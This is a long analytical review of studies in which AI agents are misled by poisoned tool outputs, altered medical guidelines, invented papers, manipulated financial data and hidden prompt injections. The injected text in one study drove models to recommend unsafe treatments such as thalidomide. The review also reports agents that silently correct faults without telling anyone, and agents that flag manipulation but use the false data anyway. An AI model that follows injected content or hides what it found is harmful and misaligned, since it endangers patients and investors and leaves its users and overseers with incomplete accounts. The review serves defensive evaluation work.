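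Agents can also correct a fault without reporting it. Tao and Yin had two people review 77 runs in which corruption reached the agent, many of them from agents set up to make a second attempt. The agent made a relevant check in 64 runs and recovered the right answer in 60, but explicitly reported a problem in only one. The pharmacist would get the correct dose from such an agent, but nobody would learn that the database needed repair.

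### The same false number from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also placed the false content directly in the user's message. The models adopted false calculations 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, 3.8% when the number appeared under a heading that marked it as context, as in a simple RAG system, and 1.8% when the user supplied them. The override rate fell from 39.4% when a tool returned the false content to 0.2% when the user supplied it.

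The models solved about 86% of the problems alone and about 97% when the user supplied the correct result, so they apparently used the user's number when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

The difference did not appear with the other tools, so general distrust of users can't explain it. For search, adoption was 75.4% through the tool and 77.4% through the user, and for the sub-agent it was 39.0% and 36.7%, respectively. A model can redo a calculation, but it can't work out by reasoning alone who holds an office or what an unread paper found.

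Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differed in more than the source of the number. In the user condition, the agent had no tool and replied once, whereas in the tool condition it was told to use the code tool and could call it repeatedly. It also wrote the program whose output it received, and programs rarely get simple arithmetic wrong. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the word "tool". It shows that pasting false results into a prompt is a poor substitute for corrupting a real tool, which is a reason for caution with older experiments that used pasted results, including the calculator tests by Sun and colleagues.

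### When trusting the tool is rational

An agent that gives up a correct answer isn't necessarily behaving irrationally. It doesn't know that its answer is correct, and tools are usually better informed than it is. In the search tests, the models were right about 55% of the time alone and 94% of the time with clean results. The same break-even calculation as for GPT-4o on HotpotQA applies here, on the assumption that the agent always follows the tool and that every corrupted return leads to a wrong answer. With a share *c* of returns corrupted, its accuracy is 0.94(1 − *c*), which equals the 55% it would achieve alone when

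*c* = 1 − 0.55 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 41%.

By this estimate, the agent should follow its search tool unless more than about 40% of its results are corrupted. The 55% is an average over 14 models, while the 94% covers only six of them. Those six averaged 53% without the tool, which raises the threshold to about 44%. For calculations the threshold is only about 14%, because the same models solved 86% of the problems without help.

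The calculation supports using tools, but it doesn't justify everything the agents did. It compares always following the tool with never using it, and an agent can do better than either. At 10% corruption, an agent that always followed the tool would be right 85% of the time. An agent that knew exactly which of its own answers were correct, and used the tool only for the rest, would reach

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.94 × 0.9 ≈ 93%.

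No real agent judges its own limits that well, but the gap shows how much agents could gain from better judgement. The calculation also doesn't explain why an agent would accept 11 as the name of a chancellor, or why it would leave out a warning when its reasoning contains a different answer, since it can follow a tool and still tell the user that the result may be wrong.

The average is also misleading when an attacker chooses which questions to target. Suppose the hospital's agent answers 10,000 questions a year, 20 of them about the pharmacist's drug, and an attacker changes only that drug's record. The overall corruption rate is 0.2%, far below 41%, but the rate for questions about this drug is 100%.

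If the averages for search applied here, always following the tool would give the hospital about 3,900 more correct answers a year on the other 9,980 questions than never using it. But it would also give a false dose for all 20 questions that involve the drug, including 11 that the model could have answered correctly alone. Always following the tool is therefore better only if each of those 11 errors does less than about 350 times the harm of an ordinary wrong answer. A tenfold overdose could easily do more harm than that, since many ordinary errors do none.

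The hospital would be unlikely to notice the attack in its accuracy figures, which would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. Ignoring the database would not help the pharmacist if the attacker picked a drug too new for the model to know.

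## Results on medical agents

The medical tests are mostly simpler than those on search and calculation, and several don't let the model call tools. The most direct test, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models a patient's case and two versions of a guideline, one genuine and one altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

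### A choice between two guidelines

The team used a language model to write 500 fictional cases from emergency departments and hospital wards. Each case described the patient's history, medicines, allergies and test results, and ended with a clinical question. Two short excerpts, labelled Tool A and Tool B, followed the question. One was from a real guideline by a body such as the American Heart Association or NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service. The other was the same excerpt with a single change. Each model judged each pair once, and had to pick A or B, state its confidence from 0 to 1 and give a reason.

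The least accurate model, Mixtral-8x7B, chose the genuine version 44.0% of the time, and the most accurate, DeepSeek Reasoner, 78.2%.

The appendix to *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, gives lower failure rates for all ten kinds of change than the main text does. The main text's counts add up to 12,002 decisions, although the models made only 10,500. The appendix's counts add up to 10,500 and fit the overall rate of 40.6%, so they are probably more accurate.

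| Change to the excerpt | Altered version chosen (paper) | Altered version chosen (appendix) | Fewest and most failures by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% | 58% | 20 and 25 of 40 |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% | 46% | 3 and 37 of 50 |
| Contraindication removed or reversed | 54.9% | 46% | 30 and 39 of 70 |
| Dosing advice changed | 54.2% | 48% | 6 and 37 of 50 |
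| Applied to the wrong patients | 49.9% | 46% | 7 and 33 of 50 |
| False endorsement added | 47.4% | 43% | 13 and 21 of 40 |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% | 40% | 16 and 25 of 50 |
| Instruction to the model added | 43.8% | 38% | 1 and 52 of 60 |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% | 34% | 0 and 37 of 40 |
| Marked as an old version | 11.9% | 7% | 0 and 16 of 50 |

The last column distinguishes changes that some models could detect from changes that none could detect reliably. The best models made almost no mistakes with injected instructions, invented citations and old versions, but when warnings were removed, even the best model failed half the time.

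The categories are broader than their names suggest. One of the paper's two examples of a dosing error only adds a line that puts speed ahead of individual checks, and contains no false dose. The 54.2% figure therefore doesn't reliably predict what would happen with the pharmacist's 50 mg.

### How order shaped the choice

Models chose the first excerpt in about 73% of all decisions. They chose it 82.3% of the time when it was genuine and 63.3% of the time when it was altered, a difference of only 19 points. The difference would have been 100 points if they had always chosen the genuine excerpt, and zero if they had chosen by order alone.

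A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that a model recognises the genuine excerpt in a share *d* of decisions, and otherwise picks the first one with probability *f*. Then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*f* = 0.823 when the genuine excerpt comes first, and

(1 − *d*)*f* = 0.633 when the altered one does.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d* = 0.19, which makes *f* about 0.78. The results look as if the models recognised the genuine guideline in about one decision in five and picked the first excerpt in about 78% of the rest. The 19% is a net figure, because some changes made the altered excerpt more attractive.

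The same comparison for single models, using the appendix's counts, shows how much they differed.

| Model | First excerpt chosen when genuine | First excerpt chosen when altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.0% | 39.7% | 56.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.8% | 34.1% | 39.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.3% | 65.1% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.8% | 92.9% | 5.9 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.3% | 79.8% | −12.5 points |
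| All 21 models | 82.3% | 63.3% | 19.0 points |

GPT-4o-mini hardly responded to the content. Mixtral responded in the wrong direction, largely because it favoured excerpts with injected instructions (52 of 60) and invented citations (31 of 40).

Moving the altered excerpt from second place to first raised its chance of being chosen from 17.7% to 63.3%. This 45.6-point increase is larger than the 34-point gap between the best and worst models. In a working system, the retriever usually determines which document comes first, and PoisonedRAG showed that an attacker may be able to influence its ranking.

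The order of the excerpts probably also distorted the comparison between kinds of change. The altered excerpt came first in 252 of the 500 cases for almost every model, which suggests that each pair had the same order for all of them. For removed warnings, 11 of the 21 models failed exactly 24 of the 40 pairs, and six more failed 23 or 25. This would happen if the altered excerpt came first in 24 pairs and models that detected no difference chose the first excerpt. For contraindications, 18 models failed between 30 and 32 of the 70 pairs, which would fit if the altered excerpt came first in 31.

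On this reading, most models noticed neither kind of change, and the gap between 58% and 46% comes from the order of the excerpts. With a balanced order, both rates would have been close to 50%. The 61.7% in the paper is good evidence that models overlook missing warnings, but not that they overlook them more often than missing contraindications. A tester can avoid the problem by showing every pair in both orders and counting a success only if the model picks the genuine excerpt both times.

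### Why a missing warning is hard to notice

When the altered excerpt was an old version of a guideline, it carried a label such as "archived" and an early publication year, so a model could reject it without medical knowledge or a close reading of the other excerpt. A guideline with a missing warning has no such mark, and everything that remains in it is true and consistent.

Language models are poor at noticing missing text in general. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models compared an original document with an edited copy. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, they found insertions with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for omissions. *AbsenceBench* links the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its context as it writes, because a deleted sentence leaves no words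 to weigh. Models did much better when the researchers put a placeholder where the text was missing, and worse when there were fewer omissions to find, so a single deleted warning is hard to detect.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap in a vocabulary task. Three older Qwen models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with two wrong entries added and others with two correct entries removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% to 38% of the missing ones. The largest model restored the most, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each complete list, and a reviewer with that many false alarms would not be much help to a pharmacist.

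In the guideline test, the genuine excerpt still contained the warning deleted from the other, so a model could have noticed the extra sentence. It would then have needed medical knowledge to decide whether that sentence had been removed from one excerpt or added to the other. A preference for the fuller text would help with removed warnings but hurt in other cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, chose the excerpt with the invented citation in 37 of 40 pairs.

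Missing allergy information was easier for some models than missing warnings. DeepSeek Reasoner failed only 3 of the 50 pairs with missing allergy information, but 24 of the 40 with missing warnings. Many of the allergy cases listed the patient's allergies, which gave the model a reason to look for advice about them. Some of the allergy changes also replaced the warning with a recommendation to use the drug, so there was a false statement to find.

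An agent that looks up only one guideline has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the pharmacist's drug must not be combined with a certain heart medicine, and this warning is missing from the database. The agent still reports the correct dose of 5 mg. Everything in its answer is true, but the patient may receive a dangerous combination. The agent can supply the warning only if its model learned about the interaction in training and mentions it unprompted. Omar and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens, because they always gave their models both versions.

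This kind of corruption also needs a different scoring rule, because the adoption rate counts answers that repeat a falsehood, and here there is none. The tester has to list in advance what a safe answer must contain, then check each item separately. An automatic judge that reads the answer as a whole may have the same weakness as the agent. In an example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), such a judge passed every version of a clinical note, while checking each fact separately identified one that was missing.

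### Stated reasons and confidence

When the models chose the wrong excerpt, they described the two excerpts as identical or equivalent in 67.2% of cases. In 17.6% they gave the excerpt's position as the reason for their choice, and in 6.7% they treated the suspicious text as a strength, for example by praising an invented citation for its transparency. In the rest, they answered that neither excerpt addressed the question but picked one anyway.

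The paper applies these percentages to all 4,266 wrong choices. The appendix's counts cover only 1,327 of them, which is exactly the number of wrong choices made by six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The percentages may therefore not hold for the other 15 models.

In 298 of 3,000 decisions (about 10%), the same six models chose correctly and cited a real difference in clinical content. They made nearly as many correct choices, 285, based only on position. A stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice, but the models rarely claimed to have found the clinical change.

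The paper's figures on confidence are inconsistent. It gives the share of errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9 as 35.5% in its results, 44.3% in its discussion, and 40.1% in an appendix table. It also states that only two models were significantly more confident when they were right, but the test results in the appendix show a clear difference (*p* < 0.001) for ten models, which were also the ten most accurate.

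Even for those ten, the average gap was at most 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1. If a hospital accepted only choices with a confidence of at least 0.9, it would still let through about 40% of the errors, according to Gorenshtein and colleagues' table. It could also reject almost half of the correct choices, whose median confidence was exactly 0.9.

### What the forced choice leaves out

The 40.6% is not an adoption rate, so it is not comparable to the 68.0% that Yang and colleagues found for web search. The models could not answer that the excerpts looked the same, ask for another source or decline to choose, so a model that noticed nothing still had an even chance of success. The test was also easier than real use because the prompt told the models to judge which source deserved more trust, a hint that a pharmacist's question would not contain.

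Choosing the altered excerpt also would not always have led to bad advice. In one appendix example, the question is which brain scan a stroke patient needs, but the removed warning concerns blood thinners, so both excerpts give the same answer about the scan. In the example of an old version, the clinical text is identical and only the label differs. The researchers recorded which source a model chose and did not ask it to treat the patient.

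Omar and colleagues describe their models as agents, but each one replied once, without tools, retrieval or memory. Their study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The models are also old. The newest from OpenAI was GPT-5-Nano, a small model from August 2025. Nan (2026) cautions in a review article, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, that findings on earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones.

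The three tested models that reason before answering were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. The paper gives two *p*-values for this difference, one below 0.001 and the other 0.054. Three models are too few to establish whether reasoning improves accuracy, but the result agrees with Yang and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models with and without reasoning.

Medical agents can mishandle live tools even without an attack. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, with five tools and no attack, on 107 clinical tasks. The agents had to examine scans, pathology slides and reports without being told which tools to use. The best model reached the right outcome in 31.54% of the tasks. Telling the models which tool to use next raised accuracy by up to 35%, so many of the failures came from handling the tools badly. Medical tests of corrupted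 tools therefore also need runs without an attack.

Tool faults can also make agents fail tasks they would otherwise complete. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), unprotected clinical agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with tool faults on tasks they had solved without faults.

### Invented services on the web

An earlier study did give its agents live tool calls. In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) connected seven models to a search tool and an email account. They saved real search results for health questions, mixed in false pages and served the mix in a closed environment. Some questions were ones a patient might ask, such as where to find home care for a relative with dementia. Others came from clinical work, such as a request for guidelines on preventing heart disease. The team ran each experiment three times.

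| Model | Share of attacks in which the agent passed on the false information |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| OpenAI o1 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30% |

The search results always contained the false page, so these figures are close to adoption rates. The researchers had expected them to be nearly 100%. They attribute Llama's low rate to weak ability rather than resistance, as with Llama-3 and the fake-paper trap.

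The kind of falsehood matters more than the high numbers. The researchers had GPT-4o invent a plausible product or service, such as a charity that offers grants to families whose child needs an organ transplant. A model's stored knowledge doesn't cover every charity, so it can't be used to contradict this claim. An agent asked to find such grants would need to check an official register or some other independent source. The results show how easily agents pass on an unknown name, but offer little evidence about false doses or reversed treatment advice, which a model's stored knowledge may contradict.

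This may explain an apparent conflict with the guideline test. DeepSeek's reasoning model was the most accurate of 21 models when it had a genuine excerpt next to the altered one, but in Qiu and colleagues' test, an early model from the same line passed on more false information than any other. Reasoning can help a model compare two texts, but it can't show that a plausible charity doesn't exist. Qiu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models were especially vulnerable, although OpenAI's o1 had the second-lowest rate in their table.

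They also tested prompt injection with a hidden line instructing the agent to rank a certain product first. This succeeded in 7% to 36% of attempts, depending on the model. Merely placing false content in the results succeeded more often for every model. However, the two rates measure different outcomes, and moving an item up a ranking may be harder than getting it mentioned.

### Manipulated advice in conversations

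Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied much more dangerous advice in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a peer-reviewed paper in *JAMA Network Open*. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

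In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's second message, which asked for treatment. In some scenarios, the text steered the model towards a questionable treatment, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure. In the most dangerous ones, it supplied forged evidence, including meta-analyses and guideline excerpts. The researchers then checked whether the model recommended the unsafe treatment in its next reply.

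The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without an attack (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it in every attacked conversation, and Claude in 30 of 36. Two messages later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Part of this persistence was not due to the attack, since 10 of 36 opioid conversations without an attack also contained mildly inappropriate advice at that stage.

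The article reports success in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely harmful advice and 42 of 45 with advice one level less harmful. However, it lists five scenarios at the extremely harmful level and four at the next level down, which would make 45 and 36 conversations, so the two results appear to be swapped. Both success rates are above 90%, so a swap would not change the conclusion.

Lee and colleagues also tested the most dangerous scenario on larger models. In it, a pregnant woman asks about nausea, and the attack promotes thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in 5 of 5 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4 of 5, and none of them did so without the attack. With so few attempts, even 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate of about 55%.

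The hidden text reached these models through the user's message, not through a tool. It also combined instructions with forged evidence, so the results can't show whether the models followed the instructions or believed the evidence. An agent that read the same forged guideline in a tool return, without the instructions, might behave differently. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to this case. The benchmark places false evidence in a retrieved passage or a false argument in a chain of reasoning, and pairs each with a clean version of the same exam question.

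A patient's account can also be wrong. In the peer-reviewed study *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put invented details into clinical prompts. Depending on the model, 50% to 83% of the replies accepted or elaborated on these details. *MedDialBench* (2026) compared the effects of made-up and withheld information in 7,225 conversations between a simulated patient and five leading models. Made-up information lowered diagnostic accuracy 1.7 to 3.4 times as much as withheld information did.

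This doesn't contradict the findings on missing warnings. A diagnostic agent can ask about symptoms that the patient hasn't mentioned, and it has reason to, because a patient's first description is expected to be incomplete. An agent that reads a guideline has no similar reason to ask what is missing. *MedDialBench* also left out physical examinations and laboratory tests, which might have exposed some of what the patient made up.

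### From a false answer to an injured patient

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. The cases were fictional, the conversations were simulated, and no clinician or patient acted on the answers. The risk of injury for each question can be written as

delivery rate × adoption rate × share of false answers that someone acts on × share of those actions that cause injury.

The researchers usually set the first rate themselves by showing the model the false content. They measured the second rate, or something close to it, and left the last two unknown. The first rate is also unknown outside the laboratory, since these studies don't record how often real guideline databases contain altered or damaged entries.

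Some benchmarks instead estimate how severe the harm from an answer could be. *MPIB* (2026), a test of prompt injection in medicine, has a language model identify the type of harm an answer could cause and rate its severity. *MPIB* argues that an ordinary success rate counts harmless compliance with an injected instruction the same as a lethal recommendation. A severity rating distinguishes the two, but it is still a judgement about the text, made without knowing who would read it.

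The risk can depend heavily on who reads the agent's answer. If pharmacists caught nine out of ten tenfold overdoses before the drug reached a patient, the same adoption rate would cause a tenth of the harm it would cause without checks. They would probably catch far fewer missing warnings, because a correct dose gives them no reason to look further. Omar and colleagues are most concerned about places with few doctors, where people may use an agent as their first source of medical advice and have no one to check its answer.

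## Results in scholarly research, finance and law

A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose because they know the usual range for similar drugs. People who ask an agent to check a claim, review a field of research or pick investments often have no comparable reference for spotting errors. Zhan and colleagues used POTEMKIN to study claim checking and literature review in more than 11,000 runs. In one set of experiments, agents judged claims after a search that returned some false passages. In the other, they reviewed literature in a real citation network that contained invented papers.

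### False passages among search results

The agents had to decide whether each of 150 claims was true. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checking systems. They covered general subjects, such as New Zealand's abortion law, so the results apply only indirectly to research findings. Each search returned ten passages, of which the researchers made one, three or five false. All five models date from 2024. The table gives the drift rate, the share of verdicts that were wrong.

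| Model | No false passages | One in ten | Three in ten | Five in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| All five | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

On average, increasing the number of false passages from one to three had a large effect, and increasing it from three to five had very little. But DeepSeek-V3 kept getting worse, while Claude did better with five false passages than with three. Claude's improvement may be because it declined to give a verdict more often when half the passages contradicted the rest, and the drift rate leaves out those runs.

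One passage in ten may have done so much damage because it addressed the claim directly, while some of the genuine passages may only have covered the same subject.

Zhan and colleagues also varied the writing style of the false passages. Neutral text in the style of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal academic text with citations and statistics, and 36.9% for informal rumours. The neutral style was the most misleading for every model. Zhan and colleagues think that training has made models less likely to accept openly persuasive text. Another possibility is that neutral text looks more like an ordinary search result. A tester who writes every falsehood in an academic style will probably make an agent look safer than it is.

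### Cautious wording

In a smaller experiment, Zhan and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that made the same claim, one with cautious wording (such as "results suggest") and one with confident wording (such as "results prove"). The models rejected 14.5% of the true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. The wording made little difference for false claims, which the models accepted 43.1% of the time when it was cautious and 45.7% when it was confident.

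If this pattern is real, it would put the most careful sources at a disadvantage. A systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, might conclude that a drug "probably" prevents strokes, while the manufacturer's press release leaves out that word. An agent that treats caution as a sign of falsehood would trust the press release more. An attacker could also make the agent reject a true finding by adding words such as "may" and "suggests", and comparing the facts in the original and altered texts would not reveal the change.

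The evidence that cautious wording makes models reject more true claims is thin. The percentages correspond to about 10 rejections among 69 cautious claims and 5 among 73 confident ones. A significance test gives *p* ≈ 0.14, so a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the wording had no effect. Only Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 rejected more true claims when the wording was cautious. GPT-4o and Claude showed no difference, and Qwen2.5 showed a slight one in the opposite direction. A team whose agent reads research papers should test for the effect on its own model before assuming it exists.

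### Invented papers in a citation network

For the second set of experiments, Zhan and colleagues copied 9,878 real papers and their references from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and added invented papers. The agents could search for papers, open one, or list its references, in at most ten tool calls. A typical task was to review the most influential papers on Adam, a method for training neural networks. The search might return an invented survey with a believable title, conference and citation count. The survey's references were also invented, and following them led back to the survey after two, three or five steps.

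This trap can waste an agent's effort even if the agent believes nothing it reads there. If an agent has ten calls and uses four on invented papers, it can open at most six real ones. If it dismisses every fake, its adoption rate is zero. Its review may contain no false statements but still leave out important work, and the user has no way of knowing.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 opened at least one invented paper in about 95% of their runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. In the runs where they opened one, invented papers made up 45% to 73% of the papers they visited, depending on the model. Llama-3 rarely used the tools enough to count as tested.

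The waste was small in absolute terms. Agents that entered the trap made 3.8 retrieval calls on average, two of them for invented papers. They kept returning to the same invented papers in only 0.9% of all runs, so the abstract's description of agents collapsing into "infinite loops" is exaggerated. Longer loops wasted no more of the agents' effort than short ones, probably because so few agents went round a loop more than once.

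The invented papers also affected the content of some reviews. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both presented the fake survey on Adam as a key paper, and Qwen2.5 repeated its invented count of 450 citations. Claude reported that it could not find the original Adam paper and relied on prior knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 reported that it had not found the foundational papers but still followed the fake references.

The agents entered the trap in 55.4% of runs when the invented papers named leading conferences or journals, and in 26.4% when the venues were also made up, which made the fakes obvious. GPT-4o still entered the trap in 52.4% of runs with made-up venues.

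### Why the two weaknesses need separate tests

Zhan and colleagues argue that an agent's resistance to false passages barely predicts its resistance to invented papers. They trained a statistical model on the results of each experiment and used it to predict the results of the other. The predictions scored 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The main results don't support the abstract's further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the four models that used the tools properly, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both.

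A later test of five newer models gives a better reason to measure both. Each model had up to 100 runs per test.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with five false passages in ten | Runs that entered the citation trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Average | 42.5% | 72.7% |

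The older models had an average drift rate of 58.4%, so the newer ones were clearly better at judging claims. The newer models were no better at avoiding invented papers, since the older ones also averaged 72.7% if Llama-3 is left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fewer wrong verdicts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but entered the trap more than twice as often. One explanation is that it follows more references. Even the older Claude entered the trap in 50.9% of the runs in which it opened a paper and followed a reference. A university that tested only false passages would conclude that the newer Claude was safer for literature reviews, although it would enter the trap more often.

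### Investment advice from manipulated data

In finance, false information about risk can lead to advice that looks sensible but doesn't suit the client. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *AgentDrift*. In a paired test, they replayed real advisory conversations with ten investors, each of whom made 23 decisions. At each step, the agent looked up ten stocks, could also read the news, and recommended three to five of the ten.

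Each stock had a risk rating from 1, for safe companies such as Procter & Gamble, to 5, for Tesla. An investor with low risk tolerance should have received nothing rated above 2, and one with moderate tolerance nothing above 3. The corruption replaced each rating *r* with 6 − *r*, so Tesla's 5 became 1. It also changed the volatility figures to match, added three false headlines and listed a very risky fund as safe.

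With corrupted data, the agents recommended at least one unsuitable stock in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. With clean data, they already did so in 46% to 78%, so the corruption caused only part of the problem. The test makes mistakes easy, because a single unsuitable stock is enough to count and only four of the ten stocks suited an investor with a low tolerance. Three stocks picked at random for that investor would include an unsuitable one

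1 − (4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8) ≈ 97%

of the time. For a moderate investor the figure is 83%. The study had five investors of each kind, so random choice would average 90%, and with corrupted data the worst models did about as badly as that.

NDCG, the usual measure of recommendation quality, hardly reflected the problem. It adds up a grade for each recommended stock, giving more weight to stocks near the top of the list, and compares the total with that of the best possible list. Each stock had the same grade for every investor, so replacing Verizon with the riskier Amazon made little difference to the score. Wu and colleagues also calculated a version that gave unsuitable stocks a grade of zero.

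| Model | Turns with an unsuitable stock (corrupted data) | Usual score: clean → corrupted | Score with unsuitable stocks at zero: clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 0.654 → 0.632 | 0.278 → 0.272 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 67.8% | 0.656 → 0.673 | 0.505 → 0.298 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 0.692 → 0.700 | 0.384 → 0.305 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.4% | 0.651 → 0.707 | 0.383 → 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 0.728 → 0.727 | 0.443 → 0.333 |
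| Mistral Large 3 | 90.0% | 0.691 → 0.722 | 0.508 → 0.335 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6% | 0.744 → 0.723 | 0.467 → 0.290 |

For four of the seven models, the usual score rose when the data was corrupted. A bank that monitored only this score could conclude that its agent was improving.

Wu and colleagues deliberately made the corruption extreme, which an operator would notice at once by comparing the ratings with a reference list. They therefore tried smaller changes on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they moved each rating by at most one point and left the headlines unchanged, Claude still recommended an unsuitable stock in 93.9% of turns. A one-point change is enough to make a stock rated 3 look suitable for a cautious investor.

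The evidence on false headlines alone is weaker. On a scale where 0 means identical recommendations, the lists with and without the headlines differed by 0.176. But when the researchers repeated clean sessions with models accessed through commercial services, including Claude, the lists differed by 0.174 to 0.230, so the headlines may have had no effect.

### Detection without better advice

Agents rarely objected to the manipulated data. Claude noticed the reversed ratings in about 5 of 230 turns, but it still used the tool's figures instead of its stored knowledge. It also described high-risk stocks in reassuring terms in 69% of turns, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-7B.

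*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study, expanded the test to eight models and tried ways to make the agents detect the manipulation. Asking an agent to verify its own recommendation failed because the agent checked it against the same false data. A cross-check against stored knowledge detected the manipulation much better, flagging the data in 99% to 100% of turns on one leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall.

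The advice probably didn't improve because the agent didn't act on its own flag. It would have had to discard the ratings, replace them or decline to recommend anything, but it apparently kept using them. Tao and Yin, who cite this result, count an agent as having recovered only if its final answer is correct, so flagging a problem and then repeating the false answer doesn't qualify. A hospital should use the same rule for its medication agent, because a warning in a log doesn't help the pharmacist if the answer still gives the false dose of 50 mg.

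Wu and colleagues also checked Gemma 3's activations for signs that it detected the manipulation. The activations differed between reversed and randomly shuffled ratings, which they interpret as the model distinguishing manipulation without acting on it. This is weak evidence, because the two versions contained different numbers and could produce different activations even if the model recognised neither as false. Directly changing the activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

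Routine disclaimers can also make advice look safer than it is. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) therefore scores a recommendation of a dubious fund as an endorsement even if the agent adds that the user should consult a financial adviser. That disclaimer would be just as appropriate after good advice, so the user can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

### Trading agents with falsified news

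A trading agent can buy or sell without anyone reviewing its decision first. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave two such agents fabricated news and social media posts but left the market prices unchanged. One agent, which adapted its strategy as it went, overreacted to the invented crises and breakthroughs and earned less than it did with genuine news. The other followed a more fixed procedure. False stories still influenced its decisions, but its returns stayed stable, which *TradeTrap* attributes to the limits built into the procedure. The returns alone would not have revealed this influence, just as the bank's usual score did not reveal unsuitable stocks.

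An attack's success can depend on how the false content is presented. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes an attack that never succeeded when an explicit marker identified the content as adversarial, but succeeded 46% of the time when the same content blended into the news feed. It also cites a 26.67% success rate for AutoRed-Trader, which improves its misinformation using feedback from the agent it attacks. The 46% and 26.67% rates come from different set-ups, so they don't show which attack is stronger.

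False news can also affect many trading agents at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs and found that none both checked where news came from and compared sources. Developers often copy a few designs that use the same models and news feeds, so one false story can make many agents sell together. In a simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. The risk in a real market would depend on how much of the trading such agents did and how quickly other traders stepped in to buy.

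Some trading systems divide the work between analyst agents, which read the news, and a coordinator, which decides what to do. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) examines how false signals spread through these systems and identifies social media as the most exposed of their usual sources. The coordinator has the same weakness as any agent that relies on a sub-agent's summary.

### Legal research

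It is unclear whether anyone has run a controlled test of legal research agents with false authorities, such as invented or altered court decisions. Wang and Saxena extend their threat model to law, which identifies possible weaknesses but doesn't measure how often agents would be misled. A paired test could include an invented decision, a real decision with its outcome reversed, and an overruled decision with no notice that it was overruled.

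### What makes an error checkable

In each field, people can settle some questions by looking up a record, while others need expert judgement.

| Field | Easy to check in an independent record | Hard to check | When an error is likely to come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly research | Whether a paper exists and whether its publisher has retracted it | Whether the paper supports the claim, and what the review has left out | When another researcher repeats the search, if anyone does |
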